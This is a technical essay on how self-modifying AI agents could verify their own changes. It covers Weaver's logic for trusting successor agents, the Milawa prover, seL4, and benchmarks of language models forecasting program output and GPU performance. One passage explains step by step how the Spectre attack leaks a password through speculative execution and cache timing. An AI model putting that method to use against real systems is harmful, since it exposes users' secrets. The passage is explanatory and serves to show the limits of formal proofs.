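Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, starts with a milder case, in which an agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems. The agent may act once it has verified a statement *A*. The assistant, which uses the same formal system, reports that it has proved *A*. The agent can conclude only that *A* is provable, and it can't infer *A* from that. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that every line will be correct.

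The agent can have the same problem with its own reasoning. It might find a short proof that *A* is provable, even though the proof of *A* itself is too long for any computer to write out.

Weaver notes that a designer can solve both cases by changing the agent's rules so that a proof of "*A* is provable" permits the same actions as a proof of *A*. But the new rule doesn't cover every case. Suppose the agent may act if a statement *A*(*n*) holds for all numbers *n*, and it has proved that each *A*(*n*) is provable. It still can't conclude that *A*(*n*) holds for all *n*.

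No choice of formal system removes this gap. Let *A*(*n*) be "*n* isn't the code number of a proof of 0 = 1". The system can prove that, for every *n*, *A*(*n*) is provable. If *n* isn't such a proof, a mechanical check confirms *A*(*n*), and if it is, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including *A*(*n*). If the system could conclude from this that *A*(*n*) holds for all *n*, it would have proved its own consistency.

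Weaver's repair adds a symbol, □, to the language. □*A* means that *A* is assertible, or that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The rules allow a step from *A* to □*A* but leave out the general principle □*A* → *A*, which would bring back the contradiction. They also restrict reasoning about □ to intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false.

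A sentence that denies its own assertibility shows why the principle must be dropped. Let *L* be "*L* isn't assertible". If *L* holds, then □*L* follows by the permitted step, which contradicts *L*, so the system proves "not *L*". If the system also had □*L* → *L*, it could conclude from "not *L*" that *L* isn't assertible. This conclusion is *L* itself, so the system would have proved both *L* and "not *L*".

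With these rules, the system can prove that each of its own theorems is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the conclusion is □*A* rather than *A*. Weaver then changes the agent's rules so that whenever *A* permits an action, □*A* permits it too. If the assistant reports a proof of *A*, the agent concludes □*A* and acts. The same rule covers statements about all numbers *n*, since the agent may move from "each *A*(*n*) is assertible" to "it is assertible that *A*(*n*) holds for all *n*".

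Acting on □*A* is safe only if the system never proves □*A* for a false *A*. Weaver proves that it never does so for statements of arithmetic if the axioms he started with are true. The agent can't prove that they are, so its designers have to accept this from outside the system, as they would for any other formal system.

Weaver acknowledges that self-modification is harder, because the agent must approve in advance every judgement its successor might make. One of his two answers is to let the successor prove theorems but not act on them. For an agent that edits itself, that could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The successor is then another assistant, so the repair applies.

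The other answer lets the successor act. The first agent may take an action if it proves that the action leads to □□…□*G*, with *κ*₁ boxes in front of the goal. The second needs *κ*₂ boxes, the third *κ*₃, and each number is one higher than the next:

$$\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 + 1, \quad \kappa_2 = \kappa_3 + 1, \quad \ldots$$

The second agent's standard has one box fewer than the first agent's. When the first agent reasons about the second agent's proofs, it adds one box, which makes the second agent's standard match the one the first agent must meet. Each agent can therefore approve the next using the same formal system, and the sequence of agents can continue indefinitely.

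No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because a whole number can't go down by one forever. The system is still consistent, since any contradiction would use only finitely many of the equations, and ordinary numbers can satisfy those. Weaver suggests thinking of *κ*₁ as some unspecified very large number. He assumes without proof that his earlier results carry over to the enlarged system.

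The result is a logical permission whose meaning is rather unclear. An agent that proves □*G* for an arithmetical *G* has a guarantee that *G* is true. What the agent gains is less clear when the number of boxes is not a definite number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless line of agents whose reasoning never falls below a set strength, but Weaver thinks these also have a nonstandard flavour. He thinks that is probably unavoidable unless somebody poses the problem differently.

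Another approach is to drop the demand for certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would. Dropping certainty also gives up the guarantee, so the agent can conclude only that its successor will probably do well.

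### How Milawa replaces its own proof checker

Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people find formal proofs and checks them. It has repeatedly replaced a central part of itself, with a proof each time. Jared Davis built it for his doctorate, which he defended in 2009. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it works.

Milawa is built around a kernel of about 1,700 lines in the programming language Lisp. The kernel contains a proof checker, which confirms that each step of a proof correctly uses one of the basic rules of Milawa's logic. The checker accepts only proofs written out in full, and these are very long. For example, no basic rule turns "*A* or *B*" into "*B* or *A*", so the proof has to introduce "not *A* or *A*" and then combine it with "*A* or *B*" using a rule called cut.

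A user can write a better checker, one that accepts "*B* or *A*" in a single step, and tell the kernel to use it from then on with a command called `switch`. The kernel obeys only if the user has already proved a theorem called the fidelity claim:

> For every *x* that the new checker accepts as a proof, the original checker would accept some fully written-out proof of the same statement.

The new checker doesn't have to produce the long proof, as long as one exists. In the example, the user writes a function that takes any proof of "*A* or *B*" and builds the full proof of "*B* or *A*". The user then proves that the function always builds a valid proof with the right conclusion, after which nobody has to run it again.

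Milawa goes through ten such replacements, from its original checker at level 1 to level 11. Level 2 adds rules for "and", "or" and "not". Level 10 can rewrite one expression into another when certain conditions hold. Level 11 is a full theorem prover that can apply whole strategies as one step. Each checker verifies a proof that its replacement is faithful to the original checker, so the standard doesn't loosen from one level to the next.

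Davis used the finished prover to find these proofs and had it write them out in a form that the lower levels could check. Myreen (2019) reports that the proof file is 4 gigabytes and takes 16 hours to run.

### Why Milawa avoids Löb's theorem

The fidelity claim looks similar to the statement that Löb's theorem forbids, but it has a different conclusion:

| Statement | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | *T* proves *A* | *A* is true |
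| Fidelity | the new checker accepts a proof of *A* | *T* proves *A* |

Milawa's logic can prove a new checker's fidelity without proving the logic's own soundness. Fidelity means only that the new checker proves nothing that the old one couldn't, whether or not what they prove is true. Even someone who thought the logic was full of errors could accept this claim.

The final step, from "provable" to "accepted as a theorem", happens outside the logic. The kernel's command loop adds to its list of theorems whatever the current checker accepts. This resembles the change of rules that Weaver suggests for the agent with the assistant, because the program accepts a proof that a proof exists in place of the proof itself.

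For the same reason, the replacements are no more trustworthy than the original checker. If its logic were unsound, the checker at level 11 would be unsound too. Davis and Myreen therefore used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's and can prove it sound. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that the Lisp system underneath runs the code correctly. Together, these results mean that a run of Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. The argument now relies on HOL4, which can't prove its own soundness either.

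In an earlier, shorter paper also called *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis report that this work exposed two small bugs in the kernel. One was an omission from a table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept some badly formed definitions. They saw no way to derive a false statement from either, but Milawa had already checked all of its own later levels without revealing the bugs. This is expected because the fidelity claim compares the new checker with the old one and doesn't cover the kernel around them.

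The kernel also prevents endless loops by accepting a recursive function, one that calls itself, only with a proof that the function always stops. Without this rule, a user could define *f*(*x*) = 1 + *f*(*x*), which gives *f*(0) = 1 + *f*(0), a contradiction. A user therefore can't install a new checker without proving that it always returns an answer. Milawa is as cautious here as a safety gate that rejects every edit with an unknown outcome.

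### What the fidelity claim leaves out

A checker that rejects every proof is useless, but it satisfies the fidelity claim because it never accepts anything that the original wouldn't. A user who installed it could prove no further theorems, and could return to a working checker only if the fidelity claim for one was already on the list. The Gödel machine would rule out this rewrite because its theorem requires a gain in utility. In Milawa, the user judges whether a replacement is worthwhile.

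The proof that a new checker is faithful doesn't cover its speed either. The new checkers make proofs much shorter, but the proof of faithfulness would be just as valid if a checker took a year over each step. Davis learned how fast Milawa was by running it.

Milawa also never has to prove anything about the outside world. It can only add a definition or theorem to a list, print a line or change its checker, so it fits Weaver's easier case of a successor that may think but not act.

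An agent could use the same method for edits that are meant to preserve behaviour. Before installing the cached `read_file` function, for instance, it could try to prove that the new function always returns the same text as the old one would. The proof would fail because a file can change between two reads, and this failure would reveal the fault before it affected any task. The proof would succeed if the agent also assumed that no file changes while it runs.

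Most edits by self-modifying agents are meant to change behaviour. An agent might reword an instruction, for example, to solve tasks that it currently fails. If the new version were equivalent to the old one, the edit would have achieved nothing. To prove such an edit useful, the agent would need a theorem like the Gödel machine's, proved from axioms about the tasks and the language model.

### What the proofs assume about hardware

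*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, the slides for Davis's doctoral defence (2009), lists three conditions for trusting a proof that a computer has checked. People must have confidence in the logic, have reason to believe that the checking program is sound, and guard against mistakes by the computer. Formal proof can help with the logic and the program, but it cannot establish that a particular chip works, because a chip is a physical object.

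Davis and Myreen make the same distinction. Mathematics can answer the exact question of whether a program would do its job on a machine that followed its instruction set correctly, but whether the physical machine does follow it is an inexact question. Their proof covers 8,200 lines of machine code and is based on a detailed model of part of the instruction set of 64-bit x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs. It doesn't cover a 200-line C program that sets aside memory before the verified code starts.

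A larger example is seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart). In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what their specification describes. They later extended the proof to the machine code for some processors, so it no longer depended on the compiler, and added proofs that the kernel can stop one program from altering or reading another's data.

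The developers publish what these proofs assume. The hardware, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the code that starts the system must all work correctly, and the main proof doesn't cover the assembly or startup code. The kernel must properly manage the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be switched off or trustworthy. The proof that programs can't read each other's data also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel that can carry information. The developers say this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing.

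In January 2018, Paul Kocher and other researchers published a set of flaws called Spectre, which showed how much timing can reveal. Modern processors save time by guessing. When a program reaches a condition whose result isn't ready, the processor predicts the result and carries on. If the guess was wrong, it throws away the work and goes back. Take this fragment of C:

```c
if (i < length)
    x = probe[numbers[i] * 4096];
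```

The condition is meant to prevent reads past the end of `numbers`. An attacker first supplies many valid values of `i`, so that the processor predicts the condition will hold. The attacker then supplies a value that points far beyond the end, to where a password is stored. Before the processor has finished checking the condition, it reads a byte of the password and uses it to choose which entry of `probe` to fetch. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the fetched entry stays in the cache. The attacker can then time how long each entry takes to read, find the fast one and work out the byte.

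Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm even though they were working as designed. Every instruction gave the result that the instruction set specifies, so a proof about results alone still holds on these machines. Milawa, for example, prints the same theorems whatever the processor fetches by mistake. A proof that the fragment never reveals the password would be correct for a model of the processor that leaves out caches, but the real machine would still leak the password.

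A Gödel machine would inherit the same weakness through its hardware axioms. If they described only the results of instructions, the machine could prove that a rewrite keeps a secret safe, yet leak the secret after installing it. Adding the processor's caches and its guesses about upcoming instructions to the axioms would help against Spectre, but it would make proofs longer and cover only the effects that somebody had thought to describe. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors, and considers a version of his machine that attaches a probability to every theorem perhaps the most realistic one. Someone would still have to supply those probabilities, and before 2018 few designers would have assigned much to a leak through work that the processor discards after a wrong guess.

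## Forecasting a program's output from its text

In execution prediction, a language model reads a program's text and an input, then predicts what the program will print. The prediction covers a single run and comes with no guarantee, whereas a proof covers every run. But it works on ordinary code without the axioms a proof needs about everything the program interacts with, and anyone can score it against the program's actual output. As with the file cache, output should be easier to forecast than speed or success on tasks.

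### Short functions

*CRUXEval* (2024) is the test that most later work on execution prediction starts from. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. As *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains, the language model CodeLlama-34B wrote the functions and their inputs, and the builders then removed any with complex arithmetic or a large number of steps. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an undergraduate-level programmer could solve the remaining ones mentally. A function of this size might look like this:

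```python
def f(text):
    out = ""
    for c in text:
        if c not in out:
            out = c + out
    return out
```

In output prediction, the model gets the function and the input `"banana"` and should answer `"nab"`. In input prediction, it gets `"nab"` and has to find an input that produces it, such as `"banana"` or `"ban"`.

In January 2024, the best open-source models correctly predicted 44% of program outputs and 47% of inputs, although they had been trained on 100 gigabytes of Python code. One likely reason is that a program's text rarely shows what happens when it runs.

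Meta's researchers tried to fill that gap with the Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion weights described in *CWM* (2025). Its training data included execution traces, which record step by step what a running Python program does, and records of agents working inside containers. They also trained smaller models, with 8 billion weights, to measure the effect of the traces. According to results cited in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026), adding Python traces raised output prediction on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports for an agent to fix, the score went from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one bug.

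The smaller model became much better at forecasting what code does but no better at repairing it. This is plausible because an agent fixing a bug can usually run the program instead of forecasting its output, and it also has to find the faulty lines in a large project. A single comparison between small models doesn't rule out a benefit for larger ones, but it suggests that a model's skill at editing code can differ from its skill at forecasting the effects of edits, and that a builder has to measure them separately.

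### One loop, run 5 times and 1,002 times

CRUXEval's functions finish after a few steps, and most programs don't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most are solutions to programming-contest problems, 30 are textbook algorithms, and one is a routine from a software library. Here is the core of one contest solution, shortened and with its variables renamed:

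```python
zeros = ones = total = 0
for digit in S:
    if digit == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
print(total)
```

`S` is a string of 0s and 1s, and the loop runs once for each digit. A forecaster doesn't need to know what problem the program solves, because each pass only copies and adds small numbers. For the input `00110`, the loop runs five times:

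| Digit | zeros | ones | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. The longer input is `01` repeated 501 times, so the same loop runs 1,002 times. Chen and colleagues ask for the final output of both runs. They also ask for the program's state, meaning the values of certain variables, at two points in the longer run:

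| Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 9 |
| Final output, long run | 251502 |
| State before pass 502 | total = 63250, ones = 500 |
| State after the loop | total = 251502, ones = 2 |

With this input, a forecaster can either work through all 1,002 passes or use a pattern to skip nearly all of them. The first `01` adds 2 to `total`, the next adds 4, the next adds 6, and so on, so `total` is *n*(*n* + 1) after *n* pairs. The input has 501 pairs, which gives 501 × 502 = 251,502. Both methods give the same answer, so readers can't tell from a score which one the forecaster used.

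The test has 400 cases with four tasks each. Chen and colleagues gave all 1,600 tasks to four language models without tools or any way to run code, and kept one answer per task. They tested three of the models in two settings. In the "high" setting, the model reasons at length before it answers, with a time limit of an hour. In the "off" setting, it answers with little or no reasoning. The scores below are percentages of completed answers:

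| Model and reasoning setting | Short run | Long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
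| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro are nearly 24 points apart at predicting the state after the loop. Testing only short runs would have missed this gap, because their scores there are almost equal, at 93.0% and 91.5%.

Reasoning makes a larger difference than the choice of model, adding between 33.1 and 55.2 percentage points over all four tasks. Such a gain would be expected if a model that reasons at length is working through the program step by step. But that is slow, and a computer finishes 1,002 passes of that loop in well under a second, so running a program like this one is both faster and more accurate than forecasting its output.

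Forecasting is most useful for slow runs, but a run of several hours involves billions of steps, and no model can write them all out. A model would have to find shortcuts, such as replacing a loop with a formula like *n*(*n* + 1), and most code that an agent edits has no pattern simple enough to allow this.

### A library routine that almost no model could follow

One program in the test, from the Python network library NetworkX, uses the network simplex method to find the cheapest way to send goods through a network. Chen and colleagues ran it on 30 different networks, which gave 120 tasks per setting. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of the 120 right, including none of the 60 about the program's state. No other setting got any right.

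Strict grading explains little of this. An answer had to match the correct one character for character, but ignoring stray spaces and line breaks at the ends would have added only five correct answers across all seven settings.

This is the only library code in the test, and a self-modifying agent is more likely to edit code like this than contest puzzles. But it is a single routine, and Chen and colleagues warn that it doesn't represent library code in general. They call for library routines of intermediate difficulty, since a test that almost everyone fails can't show why the forecasts go wrong.

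### What the gap between short and long runs doesn't show

Forecasts may fail because long runs give a model more chances to make a mistake, and the scores are consistent with this explanation. Chen and colleagues compared 2,397 pairs of answers in which the same model forecast the output of the same Python program on two inputs, one giving a short run and the other a long run. The model was right only on the short run in 528 pairs and only on the long run in 147.

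Besides adding steps, the longer input can send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The state tasks also add code to the program and ask for several values in a fixed format. One wrong value makes the whole answer wrong, so part of the drop might come from having more values to get right. Isolating the effect of length would require inputs that make the program repeat the same work more times and change nothing else.

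Chen and colleagues also looked for a measurement that goes along with errors. One candidate was the total amount of data a program holds, added up over its run:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |S_t|$$

Here *T* is the number of observed steps and |*S*<sub>*t*</sub>| is the amount of data the program holds at step *t*. If models fail because they lose track of values, a larger *L* should mean more errors. Chen and colleagues often saw this pattern in the raw data, but found no sign that a larger *L* adds errors once they controlled for the task, the model, the length of the run and the peak amount of data held. A standard measure of how much a program branches, which can be calculated from its text, didn't consistently predict errors either.

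That makes it harder to know which forecasts to trust. The length of a run and the value of *L* would be of limited use anyway, because measuring them requires running the program.

In a small side experiment, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a true statement about how each of 12 hard programs works, comparable to telling it that each `01` adds 2 more than the last. The model had three tries at each program. It got 24 of 36 answers right without the statement and 26 with it. When they asked it to show its reasoning, it got 24 right either way. Some answers repeated the rule correctly but then made a mistake in the arithmetic or in copying a number. Twelve programs are too few to settle where the errors come from, but these answers hint that some occur while applying a rule the model has already stated correctly.

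### Following the code or guessing from familiar patterns

Contest solutions and textbook algorithms are widely available online. Chen and colleagues chose their own inputs, so a model couldn't recall most answers, but they note that it may still have recognized the programs. A model that recognizes a sorting routine can predict a sorted list without reading the code closely, but it will then be wrong if somebody has just changed the routine, which is the case that matters for self-modification.

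*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing the rules of the programming language. The researchers gave 11 language models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules defining what every symbol does. In one version, the rules swap familiar meanings, so that `+` subtracts, `*` divides and `<` means "greater than". A model that follows these rules evaluates `7 + 2` as 5. In another version, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols. The researchers first checked that the models could read the rules, and most could match a rule to its plain-English description almost perfectly.

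The models then had to state the final values of a program's variables. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them, on programs written by people, with the rules in one of the two notations that Thimmaiah and colleagues used:

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
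| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Three of these four models still scored above 80% with unfamiliar symbols, where they had only the rules to rely on. Swapping the meanings lowered scores far more for every model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both versions gave the models the correct rule, so the likely cause is that the old meaning of `+` interfered with applying the new one.

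Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that a model can follow the rules, at least in short programs. Those in the table are typically 19 lines long. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used a program generator to create tangled programs of around 800 lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% on those with the usual meanings, and 26% or 39% with swapped meanings, depending on the notation.

This drop doesn't prove that a model ignores the code when symbols have their usual meanings, because a person who had to read `+` as minus for 800 lines would make mistakes too. The models are also older than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, and newer ones may be better at applying the changed meanings.

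In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open models the much easier task of predicting only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. They took 491 working programs and made five broken copies of each, for example by adding a division by zero or an undeclared variable. DeepSeek's version of Qwen 32B got 99% right on the programs written by people, and 77% after the swap.

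Here unfamiliar symbols hurt most models' performance more than swapped meanings did, the reverse of the earlier result. The choice of errors may explain the difference. Four of the five kinds of error look the same after the swap, so a model can still spot them by reading the code as usual. Division by zero is the exception, because `/` now multiplies and dividing by zero is written `x * 0`. Marinov and colleagues found that the models got worse at catching this error after the swap. A sixth of all the programs contain it, so missing it every time would lower a model's score by about 17 points, most of the 22 that the DeepSeek model lost.

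On programs that a language model had translated from C++, the DeepSeek model made 822 mistakes, and in 695 of them it predicted that a broken program would run. A safety check that relied on such forecasts would mostly err by letting faulty edits through.

An agent that edits itself can unintentionally create this kind of conflict between what a function's name suggests and what its code does. The cached `read_file` function from earlier keeps its old name but may return old text. A forecaster that relies on what functions with that name normally do would expect the current text, even with the five new lines in front of it. Nobody has measured how often this happens with self-modifications.

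### Forecasting the effect of a change

In the work described so far, a model reads one program and predicts its output. An agent about to edit its own code needs to know how the edit will change the output. In *Neural Change Prediction*, Plein, Zidane and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict this change directly.

Their method starts with mutations, which are small changes that a program makes to code automatically. Take a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

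```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(b, a % b)
```

Mutating it means replacing one piece, such as an operator or a condition, and running the result:

| Change | gcd(35, 21) | gcd(21, 35) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| `b == 0` becomes `b != 0` | 35 | 21 |
| `a % b` becomes `a - b` | 7 | Crashes after calling itself too many times |

Each run gives one training example, made up of the original function, the changed function, the input, and the output before and after the change. Running the code supplies the answer, so nobody has to label the examples. Plein and colleagues started from 40 Python programs in the QuixBugs collection, whose functions average 13 lines, and recorded about three million runs. They left out changed versions that behave the same as the original. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, by continuing its training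 on a few thousand of these examples.

After the fine-tuning, the model correctly forecast the effect of a single mutation 95% of the time. On mutations that didn't crash the program, it scored 87.1%, compared with 33.3% for the untuned model. Plein and colleagues compare the 95% with a range of 10% to 33% for models without the extra training, but the 10% is for a different task, finding which line to change to get a desired output, and the 33% covers only mutations that didn't crash the program.

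The 95% is higher because it includes crashes and programs that ran out of time. These made up nearly two-thirds of the test examples, and the model caught 99% of them. A crash is easier to forecast than an output because the model only has to name the type of error, and one type accounted for almost half of the cases. Predicting crashes is useful to an agent, but a crash shows up as soon as the code runs, while a wrong answer that looks normal can go unnoticed for a long time.

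Even the 87.1% score slightly overstates how reliable the forecasts are, because a forecast counted as correct if any of up to five attempts was right. An agent can't tell which attempt is right without running the code. On the first attempt alone, the score was 84.3%.

The 33.3% score also reflects GPT-4.1 mini more than untuned models in general. Without special training for Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.0% of the short runs right on programs that are mostly harder than these. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but reasoning at length may achieve much of what fine-tuning did here.

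It is unclear whether the fine-tuned model learned how changes affect code or how these particular functions behave, because Plein and colleagues report no test on functions left out of training. Accuracy rose to 96.8% with two or three mutations at once, although more changes might be expected to make forecasting harder. The researchers attribute the rise to the larger training set, which had about 74,000 examples instead of 2,000. All those examples come from the same few dozen functions, so the training data included thousands of ways each function could fail.

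An agent could mutate its own code, record what happens and train a forecaster on the results. This would be practical for 13-line functions, because each run takes almost no time. But if each test of the agent takes minutes or hours, a few thousand runs would take far longer than testing the handful of edits it wants to make. The training data would also become outdated as the agent rewrites its code.

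Mutations also poorly represent the edits that agents make. Plein and colleagues acknowledge that their programs may not represent large changes to software, and they leave new features and reorganized code to future work. The file cache, for instance, adds a variable that persists between calls, and the cache's effect depends on what happens on the disk between those calls. Swapping one operator for another doesn't produce a change like this, and an example with a single input and output couldn't record its effect.

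### Finding an input that reveals the change

Choosing which input to forecast is another difficulty, as the mutation from `a % b` to `a - b` shows. Someone who forecasts or tests only `gcd(35, 21)` will see 7 before and after, and wrongly conclude that the edit is harmless. The forecast is correct for that input, but the agent needs an input such as `gcd(21, 35)`, where the two versions differ.

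Language models can help find inputs that make a program follow a chosen path. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models a Python program and a list of the statements executed in one run, including which way each condition went, and asked for an input that would make the program take exactly that path. The paths averaged 233 statements, and the best models succeeded on more than 65% of them. In a related task, where models judged whether a path was possible or would trigger a bug, long reasoning sometimes led them to the wrong answer.

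An agent could use this ability to find an input that reaches the line it has just edited, then run the old and new versions of the code on that input in a sandbox. If the input misses the line, the agent finds out as soon as it runs the test, so the mistake wastes only one test.

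## Forecasting how fast code will run on a GPU

The rules of a programming language define what a program outputs, but not how long it takes. The same source code can run at very different speeds when the compiler, GPU or data size changes, even if its output stays the same. The proofs about Milawa and seL4 only had to assume that the hardware carries out each instruction correctly. A speed forecast also has to account for how long each instruction takes, which depends on what else the chip is doing.

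GPU kernels make a good test of such forecasts, because a run on the hardware gives a clear number to compare them with.

### From one line of source code to the hardware

Take a kernel that smooths a long list of numbers by replacing each one with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Its core is a single line:

```c
out[i] = (in[i-1] + in[i] + in[i+1]) / 3.0f;
```

The GPU runs this line once for every value of `i`, each time in a separate thread, and thousands of threads run in parallel.

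The compiler first translates the line into instructions: three loads from memory, two additions, a division and a store, plus instructions to calculate the addresses. It may then move the loads earlier so that later instructions spend less time waiting for data. If the programmer allows slightly inexact results, it can also replace the division with a faster multiplication by one third.

On NVIDIA's chips, threads run in groups of 32. A load from the GPU's main memory takes hundreds of clock cycles, so while one group waits for its data, the hardware switches to another group that is ready. This works well only if enough groups fit on the chip at once. Each thread uses some of a limited supply of registers, the chip's fastest storage, so an edit that adds a few variables to a kernel can slow it down by leaving room for fewer groups.

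Each load checks a small cache near the processing unit, then a larger cache that the whole chip shares, and goes to main memory only if neither holds the data. Whether data is still in a cache depends on what the other threads have loaded since.

Arithmetic intensity measures how much calculation a kernel does for the data it moves:

$$\text{arithmetic intensity} = \frac{\text{floating-point operations}}{\text{bytes moved to or from main memory}}$$

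Floating-point operations are calculations on numbers that can have a fractional part. The smoothing kernel does 3 per output, two additions and a division, and each number takes up 4 bytes. Three neighbouring threads use each input, so the traffic depends on whether the input stays in a cache until the last of them has read it:

| Neighbouring values | Bytes read per output | Bytes written | Total | Arithmetic intensity |
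|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in cache | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Don't stay in cache | 12 | 4 | 16 | 3/16 = 0.1875 |

The source code is the same in both rows, and nothing in it shows which row applies.

The roofline model, a standard way to estimate a kernel's top speed, turns intensity into a limit:

$$\text{operations per second} \le \min(\text{peak calculation rate},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{intensity})$$

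*Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues, 2026) lists the compute and memory speeds of several GPUs. An NVIDIA A10 can do 16.3 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and move 600 billion bytes per second. At an intensity of 0.375, memory limits the smoothing kernel to 225 billion operations per second, about 1.4% of the peak. At 0.1875, the limit is half that, so the kernel could take twice as long.

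Dividing the peak rate by the bandwidth gives the balance point, which is about 27 operations per byte for the A10. A kernel below it is bandwidth-bound, meaning memory limits its speed, and a kernel above it is compute-bound. The smoothing kernel is far below 27 in both rows of the table, so a forecaster could misjudge its traffic by a factor of two and still put it in the right class. The class shows which edits are worth trying. Removing an addition from a bandwidth-bound kernel would gain almost nothing, while halving its traffic could double its speed.

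Whether a kernel is compute-bound or bandwidth-bound also depends on the chip. An NVIDIA A100 has a balance point of 9.7, so a kernel with an intensity of 15 is compute-bound on it. The same kernel is bandwidth-bound on an A10, which has a higher balance point.

### Estimating memory traffic without a run

Bolet and colleagues asked three language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, to estimate the arithmetic intensity of GPU kernels without running them. The tests covered five kernels, four GPUs and four programming systems. Each kernel came in four versions, including one without comments or recognizable names and one that also changed the precision of the numbers. The researchers ran each model five times on each of the 179 resulting cases. The models received the source code, the inputs, the compiler commands and the specifications of the GPU.

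An estimate counted as close if it was between 83% and 120% of the measured value. The models came this close in 8% to 14% of attempts when they received only the source code, and in 26% to 32% when they also received the compiled instructions.

The compiled instructions helped most with counting operations, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's share of close counts from 16% to 88%. Source code isn't enough because it calls functions such as arccosine by name, whereas the compiled instructions include every operation used to calculate them. For example, one kernel calculates joint angles for a robot arm using arccosines and square roots. On an AMD GPU, its intensity varied by a factor of 10.9 between programming systems, because one system's library uses far more operations to calculate these functions.

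Memory traffic was the weak point. Even with the compiled instructions, only 36% to 40% of traffic estimates were close. The instructions list every load, but they don't show which loads will find their data in a cache. The table gives the percentage of GPT-5.6 Sol's intensity estimates that were close, with the compiled instructions available:

| Kernel | NVIDIA A10 | NVIDIA A100 | NVIDIA H100 | AMD MI300X |
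|---|---|---|---|---|
| inversek2j (robot-arm angles) | 12 | 50 | 52 | 67 |
| lavaMD (forces between molecules) | 2 | 90 | 100 | 5 |
| particlefilter (likelihood updates) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| particles (collisions) | 48 | 55 | 55 | 5 |
| srad (image smoothing) | 0 | 68 | 78 | 0 |

The same lavaMD source code moves 290 megabytes of data on an A10 but only about 150 on an A100 or H100. GPT-5.6 Sol's typical estimate was 33% too low on the A10 and 7% or 8% too low on the other two chips. The A10 probably has to fetch the same data more often because its largest cache holds only 6 megabytes, compared with 40 on the A100 and 50 on the H100. Bolet and colleagues consider their measurements consistent with this explanation but didn't isolate the cause.

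The particlefilter kernel writes a temporary table of 110 megabytes and reads it back. Adjacent threads use 4-byte entries that are 276 bytes apart. GPUs move memory in larger blocks, so much of each block can be data that the thread doesn't use. For the original version of this kernel, the model's typical estimates of memory traffic were 4 to 26 times too low.

Two close estimates can also combine into a poor estimate of intensity. If the operation count is 15% too high and the traffic estimate is 10% too low, the intensity is 28% too high. Errors combining this way spoiled 18 of 40 attempts for the particles kernel on an A10.

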